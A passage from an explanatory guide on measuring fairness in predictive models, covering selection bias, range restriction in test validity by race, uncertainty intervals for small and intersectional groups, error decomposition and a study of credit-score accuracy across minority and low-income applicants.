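Bias reversal also depends on conditions that a real organisation may not meet. The decision-maker's unrecorded information must help predict the outcome, though Rambachan and Roth show that the result still holds with some random error in the decision-maker's judgement. The outcome must also be free of bias. If a prejudiced supervisor writes the performance ratings, the model will learn from those ratings however the firm selected its workers. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that includes group membership. If the model in the example could not tell the groups apart, it would predict 60% for everyone,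 the success rate of all 1,500 people accepted. When other details only partly reveal group membership, greater human bias can move the gap between the groups' average predictions in either direction.

At the Fortune 500 firm, Li and colleagues found no sign that screeners had useful private information. The firm assigned applications at random to screeners, some stricter than others. If screeners had picked good applicants using information missing from the data, the people chosen by strict screeners should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. They did no better, so a model trained on this firm's interviews probably does not overrate Black and Hispanic applicants in the way the example describes.

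### Equal rates among the selected, unequal rates among applicants

Some analysts try to make a model fair by setting a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that this adjustment can leave the groups unequal if the analyst calculates the rates only from people who were selected. This can happen even when selection depended only on recorded details and every score is correct.

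Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and in both groups the people who would repay are spread evenly across that range. The lender previously approved everyone in group A but only those scoring above 50 in group B. An analyst now wants a rule that approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. Among past borrowers who repaid, 80% of those in group A had scored above 20, and 80% of those in group B had scored above 60. The analyst therefore sets the cut-offs at 20 and 60, and both true positive rates appear to be 80% in the lender's data. Among all applicants who would repay, however, the rule approves 80% of group A and only 40% of group B, whereas a cut-off of 20 for both groups would approve 80% of each.

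Kallus and Zhou attribute this to a "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that past lenders went further down the list of creditworthy applicants in one group than in the other. They prove that the adjusted rule can then disadvantage the less favored group again, even if selection was stricter than random for both groups. In simulated loan data on 100,000 people, approval depended on the number of bank accounts and missed payments. When a rule was adjusted to give both groups the same true positive rate among approved borrowers, and that rate was between 58% and 95%, the underprivileged group had a lower true positive rate among all applicants.

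They also used the New York police data to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They adjusted a rule so that, among people police had stopped, it would target 11% of those without a weapon in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by precinct and race. The estimated rate was still 11% for White people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that people stopped by police resemble other residents of the same precinct and race in every other recorded detail, including the reasons for suspicion.

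Rambachan and Roth seem to reach the opposite conclusion about biased data because they studied a different step. Strict selection makes a group's selected members stronger than its other applicants. If the model therefore overrates the whole group, and the organisation applies one cut-off to everybody, the group benefits. If the analyst sets the group's own cut-off from those stronger members, the cut-off is too high and the group loses. Reweighting past borrowers to resemble all applicants can correct the cut-off if selection used only recorded details. It would not work in the lending example, because nobody in group B with a score below 50 has a repayment record.

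### Why correlations are lower among the selected

Researchers who study employment and admission tests usually measure accuracy by the correlation between test scores and later performance, which they call the test's validity. A correlation of 1 means performance rises in a perfect straight line with scores, and 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship. An organisation that selects on test scores ends up with people whose scores are similar, which lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction.

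Suppose that performance rises in a straight line with scores, and that individuals vary around the line by the same amount at every score. Selecting people with high scores leaves both the line and this variation unchanged. It reduces only the differences in scores, which therefore explain a smaller share of the differences in performance. The standard correction reverses this:

R = U × r / √[1 + (U² − 1) × r²],

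where r is the correlation among selected people, R is the correlation among applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of selected people's scores. If r is 0.30 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the top is 0.45 and the bottom is √1.1125, or 1.055, so R is about 0.43. The average squared error is the same in both sets of people, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that a model's predictions miss by more.

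Range restriction can affect groups unequally. If one group has lower average scores, a shared cut-off excludes a larger proportion of its members and leaves the remaining scores closer together. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, calculated the effect using ACT scores from 277,262 students at 76 institutions. A single cut-off that kept the top 60% would reduce the spread of scores to 74% of its original size among White students and to 64% among Black students.

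Roth and colleagues then simulated a million applicants, 20% of them Black, for a simple job. The test's correlation with performance was 0.30 in both groups. When the employer hired the top half, the correlation among those hired was 0.20 for White workers and 0.15 for Black workers. Correcting each group's correlation with its own value of U brought both back to 0.30. Correcting both with the overall value gave 0.32 for White workers and 0.25 for Black workers, a gap that did not exist among the applicants. They made this comparison because a well-known organisation had told them it used the overall value.

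### Test validity by race, before and after correction

Before any correction, tests of cognitive ability predict performance less well for Black people than for White people. A 2011 meta-analysis combined earlier studies covering about 904,000 White and 112,000 Black test-takers. Roth and colleagues summarise its results by setting. The last column here uses the correction formula to calculate how much larger U would have to be in the Black group for range restriction to explain the whole gap.

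| Setting | White correlation | Black correlation | Extra restriction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.34 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Civilian employment | 0.19 | 0.16 | 19% |
| Military | 0.34 | 0.17 | 110% |

In the ACT calculation, the common cut-off made U about 16% larger for Black students, which would be enough to explain the gap in education. In the simulated hiring example, U was 29% larger. Roth and colleagues therefore concluded that the differences in education and civilian employment might be largely an artefact of selection, but they did not extend this conclusion to the military.

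They calculated what would happen if organisations selected strictly by test score, with one cut-off for everyone. Berry, Cullen and Meyer (2014), in *Racial/Ethnic Subgroup Differences in Cognitive Ability Test Range Restriction*, examined how much restriction had occurred in practice, using hundreds of studies with more than a million people. In college admissions and civilian employment, it was about equal across racial groups. In the military, it was greater for Black people than for White people, but not by enough to explain the difference in validity. After correction for range restriction, validity for Black and Hispanic people was still 11.3% to 18.0% lower than for White people. For example, if the corrected correlation were 0.40 for White people, it would be between about 0.33 and 0.35 for the other two groups.

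*The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* (2013) reports a similar result for the SAT in data on more than 140,000 test-takers. The researchers corrected for range restriction within each racial group and compared grades in individual courses, since students who choose easier courses can earn higher averages. These steps made the differences in validity larger. On this evidence, range restriction probably does not explain the lower validity for Black and Hispanic test-takers, because the real data do not show the unequal restriction that the explanation requires.

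Researchers also disagree about how large the correction should be for applicants as a whole. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that their field has corrected too much. Many studies test current employees who were hired by another method, such as an interview. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself would give a U of 1.67, which raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.46. Hiring on something only moderately related to the test usually gives a U below about 1.1, which raises the same correlation to no more than about 0.33. Yet researchers had often taken U from studies where firms hired on the test and applied it to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues lowered the average estimates for many selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

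Critics objected that restriction can be substantial in studies of current employees too. In a reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, the team said it supports correction when researchers have the necessary information about applicants, which published studies often omit. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) recommends careful corrections for all selection methods, along with tests of how much the results depend on the assumptions. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions. Fine (2025) compared people already accepted with people still applying, using samples of 2,942 and 2,880 from two large financial institutions, and found no significant difference in an assessment's validity between the two groups. Range restriction evidently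 had little effect there, but the study covers only one assessment.

This dispute matters less for comparisons between groups than for the overall value of a test. Applying a U of 1.67 to both civilian employment correlations would raise the White correlation from 0.19 to 0.31 and the Black correlation from 0.16 to 0.26. The Black correlation would then be 15% lower than the White one, compared with 16% before correction.

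An employer or lender that has kept every application can calculate U instead of guessing it. For each group, it can score all applicants with its model and compare the spread of their scores with the spread among those selected. The correction is appropriate if selection followed those scores. If recruiters also relied on a private signal, selection may have changed the line as well as the spread, and the formula cannot recover the correlation among applicants.

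## Measure accuracy in a group with few outcomes

When an organisation rarely selects people from a group, an analyst has few outcomes with which to train or test a model. The analyst should therefore report an uncertainty interval for each group's accuracy and another for the difference between groups. These results apply only to people the organisation selected. Estimating accuracy among all applicants requires further assumptions, which a later section covers.

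### Hold out people and count their outcomes

Suppose a group has 250 people with recorded outcomes, of whom 25 were hired. A test set containing a fifth of the group would include about 5 hires, and an AUC based on 5 hires has a margin of error of nearly 0.3.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data because all 25 hires count in the test. The analyst divides the records into five parts, each with about the same share of hires from each group, trains the model on four parts and predicts outcomes for the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the analyst has a prediction for everyone from a model trained without them. The five models share most of their training data, so intervals based on these predictions tend to be slightly too narrow.

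The next step is to count the good and bad outcomes in each group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a true positive rate depends only on people with good outcomes, so its real sample size is the number of those people.

Related outcomes also contain less information than the same number of independent outcomes. Suppose four supervisors each rated ten workers, and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.1 among workers with the same supervisor. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses a standard adjustment for a similar problem, where several texts are by the same writer. Here, the adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1), or 1.9, so the 40 ratings count as about 21. Having only four supervisors widens the interval further.

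### An interval for the AUC

For an AUC of A, measured on g people with good outcomes and b with bad ones, a slightly simplified version of the Hanley–McNeil approximation is

variance ≈ [2A²/(1 + A) − A²]/g + [A/(2 − A) − A²]/b.

When A is 0.64, this comes to 0.090/g + 0.061/b. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Group | Hired | Not hired | Variance | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
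| Smaller | 25 | 225 | 0.0039 | 0.12 |
| Larger | 240 | 2,160 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

In the smaller group, the 25 hires account for 93% of the variance. Interviewing more people without hiring any of them would barely improve the estimate.

To compare groups, the analyst adds the variances of their AUCs to get the variance of the gap. Suppose the AUC is 0.56 in the smaller group and 0.64 in the larger one. The gap is 0.08 and its margin is 0.13, so the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.21. The model may rank people much less accurately in the smaller group, or slightly more accurately. The two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so checking for overlap can't replace this calculation.

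*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes free software for such comparisons. The software normally uses DeLong's method, which estimates the variance from the scores. For groups of 50 or fewer, or when the AUC is exactly 1, it switches to a method by Newcombe because DeLong's intervals are unreliable there. It also runs a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one, after dividing each gap by its standard error.

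Researchers tested a model that reads chest X-rays on 1,757 images, selected to include about 35 examples of each diagnosis from each of five racial groups. The AUC for identifying healthy X-rays did not differ significantly between groups, but the share of sick patients whom the model correctly classified as not healthy did. The AUC alone would not have shown this difference, which arose because a single cut-off fell at different points in the groups' score distributions.

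### An interval for a true positive rate

Suppose 40 people in the smaller group succeeded, and the model would have selected 28 of them, a true positive rate of 70%. The textbook normal interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n],

which gives 56% to 84%. The Wilson interval is based on the same theory but, in effect, adds about two successes and two failures to the data before calculating. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, works directly from the probabilities of each possible count.

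| Selected, out of 40 who succeeded | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 56% to 84% | 55% to 82% | 53% to 83% |
| 38 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

The last two rows show how the normal interval fails. It estimates the noise from the observed rate, so its estimate shrinks to zero as that rate nears 0% or 100%. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that at these extremes the Wilson limit is close to the "rule of three", a shortcut that puts the limit 3/n away from the observed rate. When the model selects all 40, the shortcut gives 92.5%.

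A bootstrap, which resamples the test data, has the same problem. If all 40 people were selected, every resample also contains 40 selected people, so the interval has no width. Anglin fixes this by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. This method also works for some measures that have no simple formula.

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases, normal intervals for high rates often contained it in less than 90% of samples, and sometimes in 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models, with answers scored as right or wrong. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian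 intervals performed well. Exact intervals were wider than necessary, but they suit an analyst who needs guaranteed coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for the difference between two rates. Suppose the model would have selected 320 of 400 successful people in the larger group, or 80%. The analyst first assumes that every rate is equally likely, then draws a few thousand plausible rates for each group from a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters are the numbers of people selected and missed, each plus one, which gives (29, 13) for the smaller group and (321, 81) for the larger. Subtracting the smaller group's draws from the larger group's gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −3 to 26 percentage points. The larger group has the higher rate in roughly 93% of the draws. A method by Newcombe that combines two Wilson intervals gives the same range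 to the nearest point. Fisher's exact test, a common alternative, is too cautious in small samples.

Anglin also calculated how many cases a given margin of error requires. Estimating a rate of about 80% to within 10 points takes about 61 people with good outcomes, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 245. If one person in ten in the group succeeds, the analyst would need recorded outcomes for roughly 610 people in that group for the 10-point margin, or 2,450 for the 5-point margin.

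### Calibration in a small group

A simple calibration check compares the average prediction with the actual success rate. If 25 of 250 people succeeded, the Wilson interval for the true rate is 7% to 14%. An average prediction of 13% is compatible with this interval, but 16% is too high.

Many analysts instead report the expected calibration error. They sort people into bins by predicted chance, then average the absolute gap between predicted and actual rates across the bins. Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing groups this way because the result depends on sample size. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a chance of about 10%. With ten bins of 25 people, luck alone produces an average gap of about 5 points. With bins of 240, it produces about 1.5, so the smaller group appears worse calibrated when it is not. A corrected version of the measure removes most of this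 bias.

### The smallest gap a test can find

Before testing, an analyst can estimate how large a gap the test is likely to detect. A true gap of 2.8 standard errors has about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. In the AUC example, the standard error of the difference is 0.065, so the gap would have to be about 0.18 to have that chance. If the model had an AUC of 0.64 in the larger group and 0.50 in the smaller one, where it would rank people no better than chance, the test would find a significant difference in only about 59% of samples. For true positive rates based on 40 and 400 people, with a rate of 80% in the larger group, the gap would have to be about 23 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

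Roy and colleagues found in synthetic medical data that whether a gap is statistically significant depends partly on the smallest gap the test can detect. They divided patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance, and counted how many of 16 disease models showed a significant gap for each division. The count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and of 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest gap the test could detect.

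Some groups are too small for even the most extreme disparity to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for selection rates. If a model rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections before the disparity is significant. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. When each person has a 90% chance of rejection, all 35 will be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and a smaller group would have no successes by chance more often than that. At a selection rate of 5%, roughly the interview rate at the Fortune 500 firm described earlier, the minimum is about 72 people.

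### A test that adapts to group size

A fixed threshold for an acceptable gap, as in the four-fifths rule covered later, is the same for a group of 10 as for a group of 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a test, called SAFT, that changes method with the amount of data. The test sorts people into four cells, according to whether they belong to the group and whether the model selects them. If every cell contains at least 30 people, it uses a normal interval for the difference in selection rates. Otherwise, it first assumes that all combinations of the four cells' shares are equally likely, updates this assumption with the counts, and draws many plausible sets of shares. It calculates the difference in selection rates for each set, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. With either method, the test reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

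To compare true positive rates, the analyst runs the same test on only the people with good outcomes. The test can't be used to compare AUCs, because the AUC depends on how the scores are ranked and not just on counts.

The table gives intervals, in percentage points, from the Adult census data. Each compares a group's rate of predicted high incomes with everyone else's.

| Group | People | Normal | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
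|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two people, the normal and bootstrap intervals are about one point wide, which is far too narrow for so small a sample. The Bayesian interval is suitably wide, but it excludes the observed gap of about −19.8 points because its starting assumption pulls the group's rate towards 50%, and two people are too few to offset that. When Ferrara and colleagues used training data to set the starting assumption, one version of the interval ran from −24.0 to 1.4, which includes the observed gap. For very small groups, analysts should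 therefore report results under more than one starting assumption.

Ferrara and colleagues also compared the test with a fixed threshold of 10 points, using 20 random splits of Adult and of the COMPAS reoffending data. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold indicated unfairness in about half the splits, but the test never found enough evidence of it. In a large Adult group, the test found a significant disparity smaller than 10 points. For at least one Adult group, though, the test's result changed with the split.

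Lowering the minimum from 30 people per cell to 10 barely changed the results. Across all splits and groups in Adult, the test detected 1,097 disparities with a minimum of 30, 1,098 with a minimum of 10 and 1,159 with a minimum of 1. The extra detections with a minimum of 1 are probably false alarms from using the normal interval with too few people. Nobody knows the true disparities in these data, so these counts can't show whether the results are correct.

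### Crossing race, sex and age

A model can perform similarly for men and women, and similarly across racial groups, yet do badly for women of one race. Checking for this requires measuring accuracy for each combination of characteristics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that each additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups, so five produce 32 groups and ten produce 1,024.

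*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) draws a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by race, sex and age, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. The number of good outcomes in a group is even smaller. In one Adult training set of 4,522 people, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) examines 228 groups that average about 20 people, about 5 of whom had the good outcome.

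Kim and colleagues derive a limit on the error in estimating the largest gap. The limit grows roughly with √(log m / n), where m is the number of groups and n is the size of the smallest. Going from 10 groups to 100 raises this quantity by about 40%, while cutting the smallest group from 100 people to 25 doubles it. They therefore recommend checking every crossed group that is large enough, and also each characteristic on its own, so that people in the smallest crossed groups are still included in at least one check.

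Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, one per group, the chance of at least one significant result would be 81% even if the model treated all the groups identically. Comparing every pair of groups would take 496 tests, so comparing each group with people outside it is better. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/32, the next below 0.05/31, and so on. SAFT's published procedure has no such correction, so the analyst must add one.

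### Borrowing information between groups

Instead of leaving small groups out, an analyst can combine each group's result with evidence from the others. A method called empirical Bayes uses

estimate = overall rate + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (group's rate − overall rate),

where τ is the typical true difference between groups and σ is the standard error of the group's rate. Suppose the overall true positive rate is 80%, τ is 5 points, and a group of 40 has a rate of 70%. Using the overall rate to calculate it, σ is about 6.3 points. The fraction is then 0.38, and the estimate is about 76%. For a group of 4,000, it would be almost exactly 70%.

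Herlihy and colleagues extend this idea with a regression that predicts a model's accuracy in each group from the group's race, sex, age and average medical history. The estimate for older Hispanic women can then use results from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The regression also includes a separate term for each group, so the estimate can match the group's own result if the data are strong enough. A penalty, chosen by cross-validation, determines how much each group's estimate depends on results from other groups.

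They tested the method on 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and treated the results from all 73,988 admissions as the true values. Their regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method were all much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

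This accuracy is an average over many groups. If the model fails one small group, borrowing from other groups pulls its estimate towards theirs and hides part of the failure. An analyst should publish the group's own count and interval beside the adjusted estimate. The approach also needs several groups, because two are not enough to estimate how much groups usually differ.

### Mistakes that change the conclusion

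A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that groups are equal, though analysts often treat it as proof. A report that gives a p-value without an interval or the number of good outcomes may be making this mistake. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in the share of readmitted patients the model had missed, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive. To support a claim of equality, an organisation should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 5 points, the earlier interval of −3 to 26 would not support the claim.

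*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that can be misread in the same way. It counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot readily explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. A gap with an interval of 4 to 30 points scores 4, and one with an interval of −3 to 26 scores 0 because it includes zero. According to the paper, a real disparity in a small group can score 0, so a score of 0 leaves open whether a disparity exists.

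Another mistake is to look through the results, pick the worst group and test it as if it had been the only candidate. Suppose 32 groups each have 40 successful people, and the true positive rate is 80% in all of them. The worst group's observed rate will still average about 67%. A report that highlights one unusual combination, without saying how many the analyst examined, may have this problem. Analysts can avoid it by naming the groups before seeing the results, or by testing the worst one again on new people.

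Tuning a model on its test data inflates the results in a similar way. If an analyst tried ten versions that each had a true AUC of 0.64 on the smaller group, and their errors were independent, the best would appear to have an AUC of about 0.74. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Measured accuracy then improves with each revision but drops when new outcomes arrive. The analyst can avoid this by using only the training data to make every choice, including the cut-off.

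Finally, a report may present results for selected people as results for all applicants. Readers can suspect this when it gives a true positive rate without mentioning the people the organisation turned away. In the lending example from the previous section, a rule approved 80% of creditworthy past borrowers in group B but only 40% of the group's creditworthy applicants.

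## Find out why one group is predicted less accurately

An analyst who finds an accuracy gap needs to know its cause before trying to fix it. Collecting more outcomes won't help if the model already has enough, nor will a new model if the application form omits information needed to predict the outcome. The formula introduced earlier from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* divides a gap into differences in misfit, small-sample error and noise, which have different remedies.

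### The parts of a prediction error

Suppose an applicant's details imply a 70% chance of repaying a loan. A lender trains the same kind of model on many different samples of past borrowers. The predictions for this applicant average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected squared error is 0.23, made up as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
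| Noise | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 | More informative details about each person |
| Misfit (bias) | (0.7 − 0.6)² | 0.01 | A more flexible model, or extra terms for the group |
| Small-sample error (variance) | 0.1² | 0.01 | More recorded outcomes, or a simpler model |

Noise is the largest part of the prediction error because a person with a 70% chance of repaying still either repays or defaults. To explain a gap in accuracy between groups, the analyst would average each part of the error within each group and compare the averages.

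For yes-or-no decisions, variance can lower the error rate. If the typical model makes the wrong decision about someone, an unstable model will sometimes make the right one by accident. Squared error avoids this complication, so it is the better measure for diagnosis.

Only small-sample error can be measured easily, by resampling. Estimates of noise depend heavily on the method. For men in the Adult income data, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* estimates an unavoidable error rate between 10% and 19% with one method and between 0.1% and 4% with another. But noise is the same for any two models that use the same details, so if one of them predicts a group better, it must have less misfit or less small-sample error. The analyst can therefore look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

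### Tests that separate the causes

| Change | If the gap shrinks | If the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more of the group's outcomes | The group had too few outcomes, or too little influence on a pooled model | Noise or misfit is the likely cause |
| Fit a separate model | The pooled model missed the group's own pattern | The groups share a pattern, or the group has too few outcomes to show its own |
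| Give the group more weight in a pooled model | The larger group dominated the compromise | The groups share a pattern, or the model was flexible enough to fit both |
| Add details about each person | The old details were less informative for this group | The new details are not the missing ones, or nothing available would help |

Training a separate model is the easiest of these tests to misread, because it removes misfit and adds small-sample error at the same time. In preliminary tests by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, separate models raised the error in both groups. Analysts can check for small-sample error by training the larger group's model on only as many records as the smaller group has. If its accuracy also drops sharply, the sample is too small to learn much about misfit from this test.

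Reweighting has a similar limit. Counting each of 150 people 33 times gives the group about as much influence as 5,000 people, but the model still learns from only 150 outcomes.

New details are often expensive to collect, so it helps to find out first where the gap is largest. In the Adult data, a model missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs and 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The job category "manager" may cover a wider range of salaries for women than for men. If so, more detailed job titles could reduce the gap.

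### A learning curve that falls and one that flattens

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of outcomes used in training. To draw one for the smaller group, the analyst trains the model on random subsets of that group's records, keeps the other group's records fixed, and tests every version on people left out of training. Each size needs many repetitions, because a single small subset may be unusual. The results often fit the formula

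error = δ + α/n^β,

where n is the number of outcomes, δ is the floor that the error approaches, and α and β describe how far above the floor the error starts and how quickly it falls.

Suppose two lenders each have 400 outcomes from a smaller group, and each has a squared error of 0.20 for that group and 0.16 for the larger one. When they train on only 100 of the 400 outcomes, the first lender's error for the smaller group rises to 0.24 and the second's to 0.21. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the gap between the error and its floor, which gives these projections.

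| Outcomes from the smaller group | First lender: error | First lender: gap | Second lender: error | Second lender: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.050 |
| 400 (all it has now) | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 1,600 (projected) | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.195 | 0.035 |
| 6,400 (projected) | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.193 | 0.033 |

The two lenders' gaps are identical today. The first lender could halve its gap with 1,200 more outcomes and would eventually close it with enough data, because its floor is 0.16. The second lender's floor is 0.19, so most of its gap would remain even with unlimited data. That floor includes both noise and any misfit that more outcomes wouldn't fix, so the second lender should next try a more flexible model, and then more details about each applicant.

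Projections like these are sensitive to their assumptions. If β were 1, the first lender's two measurements would imply a floor of 0.187, and most of its gap would be permanent too. The two versions of the curve differ by only about 0.003 at 200 outcomes, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred people. The projection also assumes that new outcomes come from the same selection process as the old ones.

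Real data contain both patterns. Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.36 for those and 0.22 for books by men. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. The curves they fitted levelled off at an error of about 0.001 for both groups, which is implausibly low for this task, so the experiment is better evidence than the extrapolation.

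In the Adult data, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The researchers projected that unlimited data would shrink this gap from 6 points to 4, but that the gap in wrongly predicting a high income would stay at about 8 points.

More data helped even less with predicting deaths among cancer patients in intensive care. In a study of 25,879 intensive care patients, a model was wrong for 12% to 30% of those with cancer, depending on their ethnic group. Extra training records did not reliably reduce these errors, and the researchers recommended adding more information about each patient, such as laboratory results. Group size was also a poor guide to accuracy. Hispanic people made up 3.4% of all the patients and had the lowest error rate of the five ethnic groups.

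### Credit scores for 50 million people

Blattner and Nelson (2021) ran most of these tests on US credit scores in the working paper *How Costly is Noise?*. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property deeds, information about lenders, and a marketing database. They used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income. The main score they studied was VantageScore 3.0, which lenders use to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt.

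Blattner and Nelson wanted to know how well the score worked for everyone who applied for a mortgage, including people whom lenders turned down. About 91% of rejected applicants had some form of credit, such as a credit card or car loan, so the researchers used serious late payment on debts other than mortgages in the next 24 months as a substitute outcome for everybody. About 4.7% of approved applicants fell behind by this measure. When all debts were counted, including mortgages, 9.5% of approved applicants and 36% of rejected applicants fell behind.

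The substitute is imperfect. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell seriously behind on another debt also fell behind on their mortgage, and only 35% of those who fell behind on a mortgage had also fallen seriously behind on another debt. The study also assumed that applicants were rejected if they had no new mortgage within three quarters of applying, which would include people who changed their minds.

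The score had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, which is 9% lower. In a check that used only approved mortgages and borrowers' self-reported race, the racial gap was 0.025 instead of 0.058. An analyst who looked only at approved borrowers could have missed more than half of the racial gap.

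Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, of whom 23% belonged to minority groups and 28% had low incomes. The table shows the AUC gap under each approach.

| Approach | Minority gap, logistic regression | Minority gap, boosted trees | Low-income gap, logistic regression | Low-income gap, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
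| Separate models | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Separate models, equal sample sizes | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.075 |
| Pooled model, groups weighted equally | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.076 |

Using a separate model for each group changed hardly anything. It did not help even the simpler logistic regression, which suggests that the lack of improvement was not because complex models could already infer group membership. The separate models also relied on similar details in similar ways. Blattner and Nelson concluded that credit history is related to default in the same way in each group.

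These results rule out a shortage of data as the cause for this model, but a small employer could still have too little. The training data included about 84,000 minority applicants. With 219 details, the formula for small-sample error gives an excess error of roughly 0.3% of the noise variance, but it would give 48% with the 460 interviews of Black and Hispanic applicants at the Fortune 500 firm. When Blattner and Nelson cut the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one, the AUC of the boosted trees fell only from 0.887 to 0.884, which confirms that 84,000 records were enough.

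### What was missing from the credit files

The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts in their credit file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a past serious default, and the AUC was lower for people with such a default.

To estimate how much this mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by how extensive their files were, whether they had held a mortgage, and whether they had defaulted. They set the AUC within each category to be the same for both groups, so that the groups differed only in the share of their applicants in each category. This reproduced 46% of the minority gap and 53% of the low-income gap. The estimate is rough because an overall AUC also depends on comparisons between people in different categories.

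Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Among those with short files and no defaults, the AUC was 0.83 for non-minority applicants and 0.75 for minority applicants. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, did not narrow the gap, but other data, such as bank transactions, might. Blattner and Nelson suggest that unstable incomes make a first default harder to foresee, but their evidence is indirect.

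Past lending decisions partly determine what is in a credit file. A person who cannot get credit builds up little credit history, which makes the next score less accurate and may lead to another refusal. So lenders may have helped to cause the half of the gap that is statistically explained by the make-up of the files.

### How many more applicants lenders would approve

Blattner and Nelson also modelled a mortgage lender that receives two signals about each applicant. One is the credit score, and the other combines everything else the lender knows. Each signal equals the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random error. The lender gives more weight to the more precise signal. It also pulls its estimate towards the average for the applicant's group, and does so more strongly when both signals are noisy.

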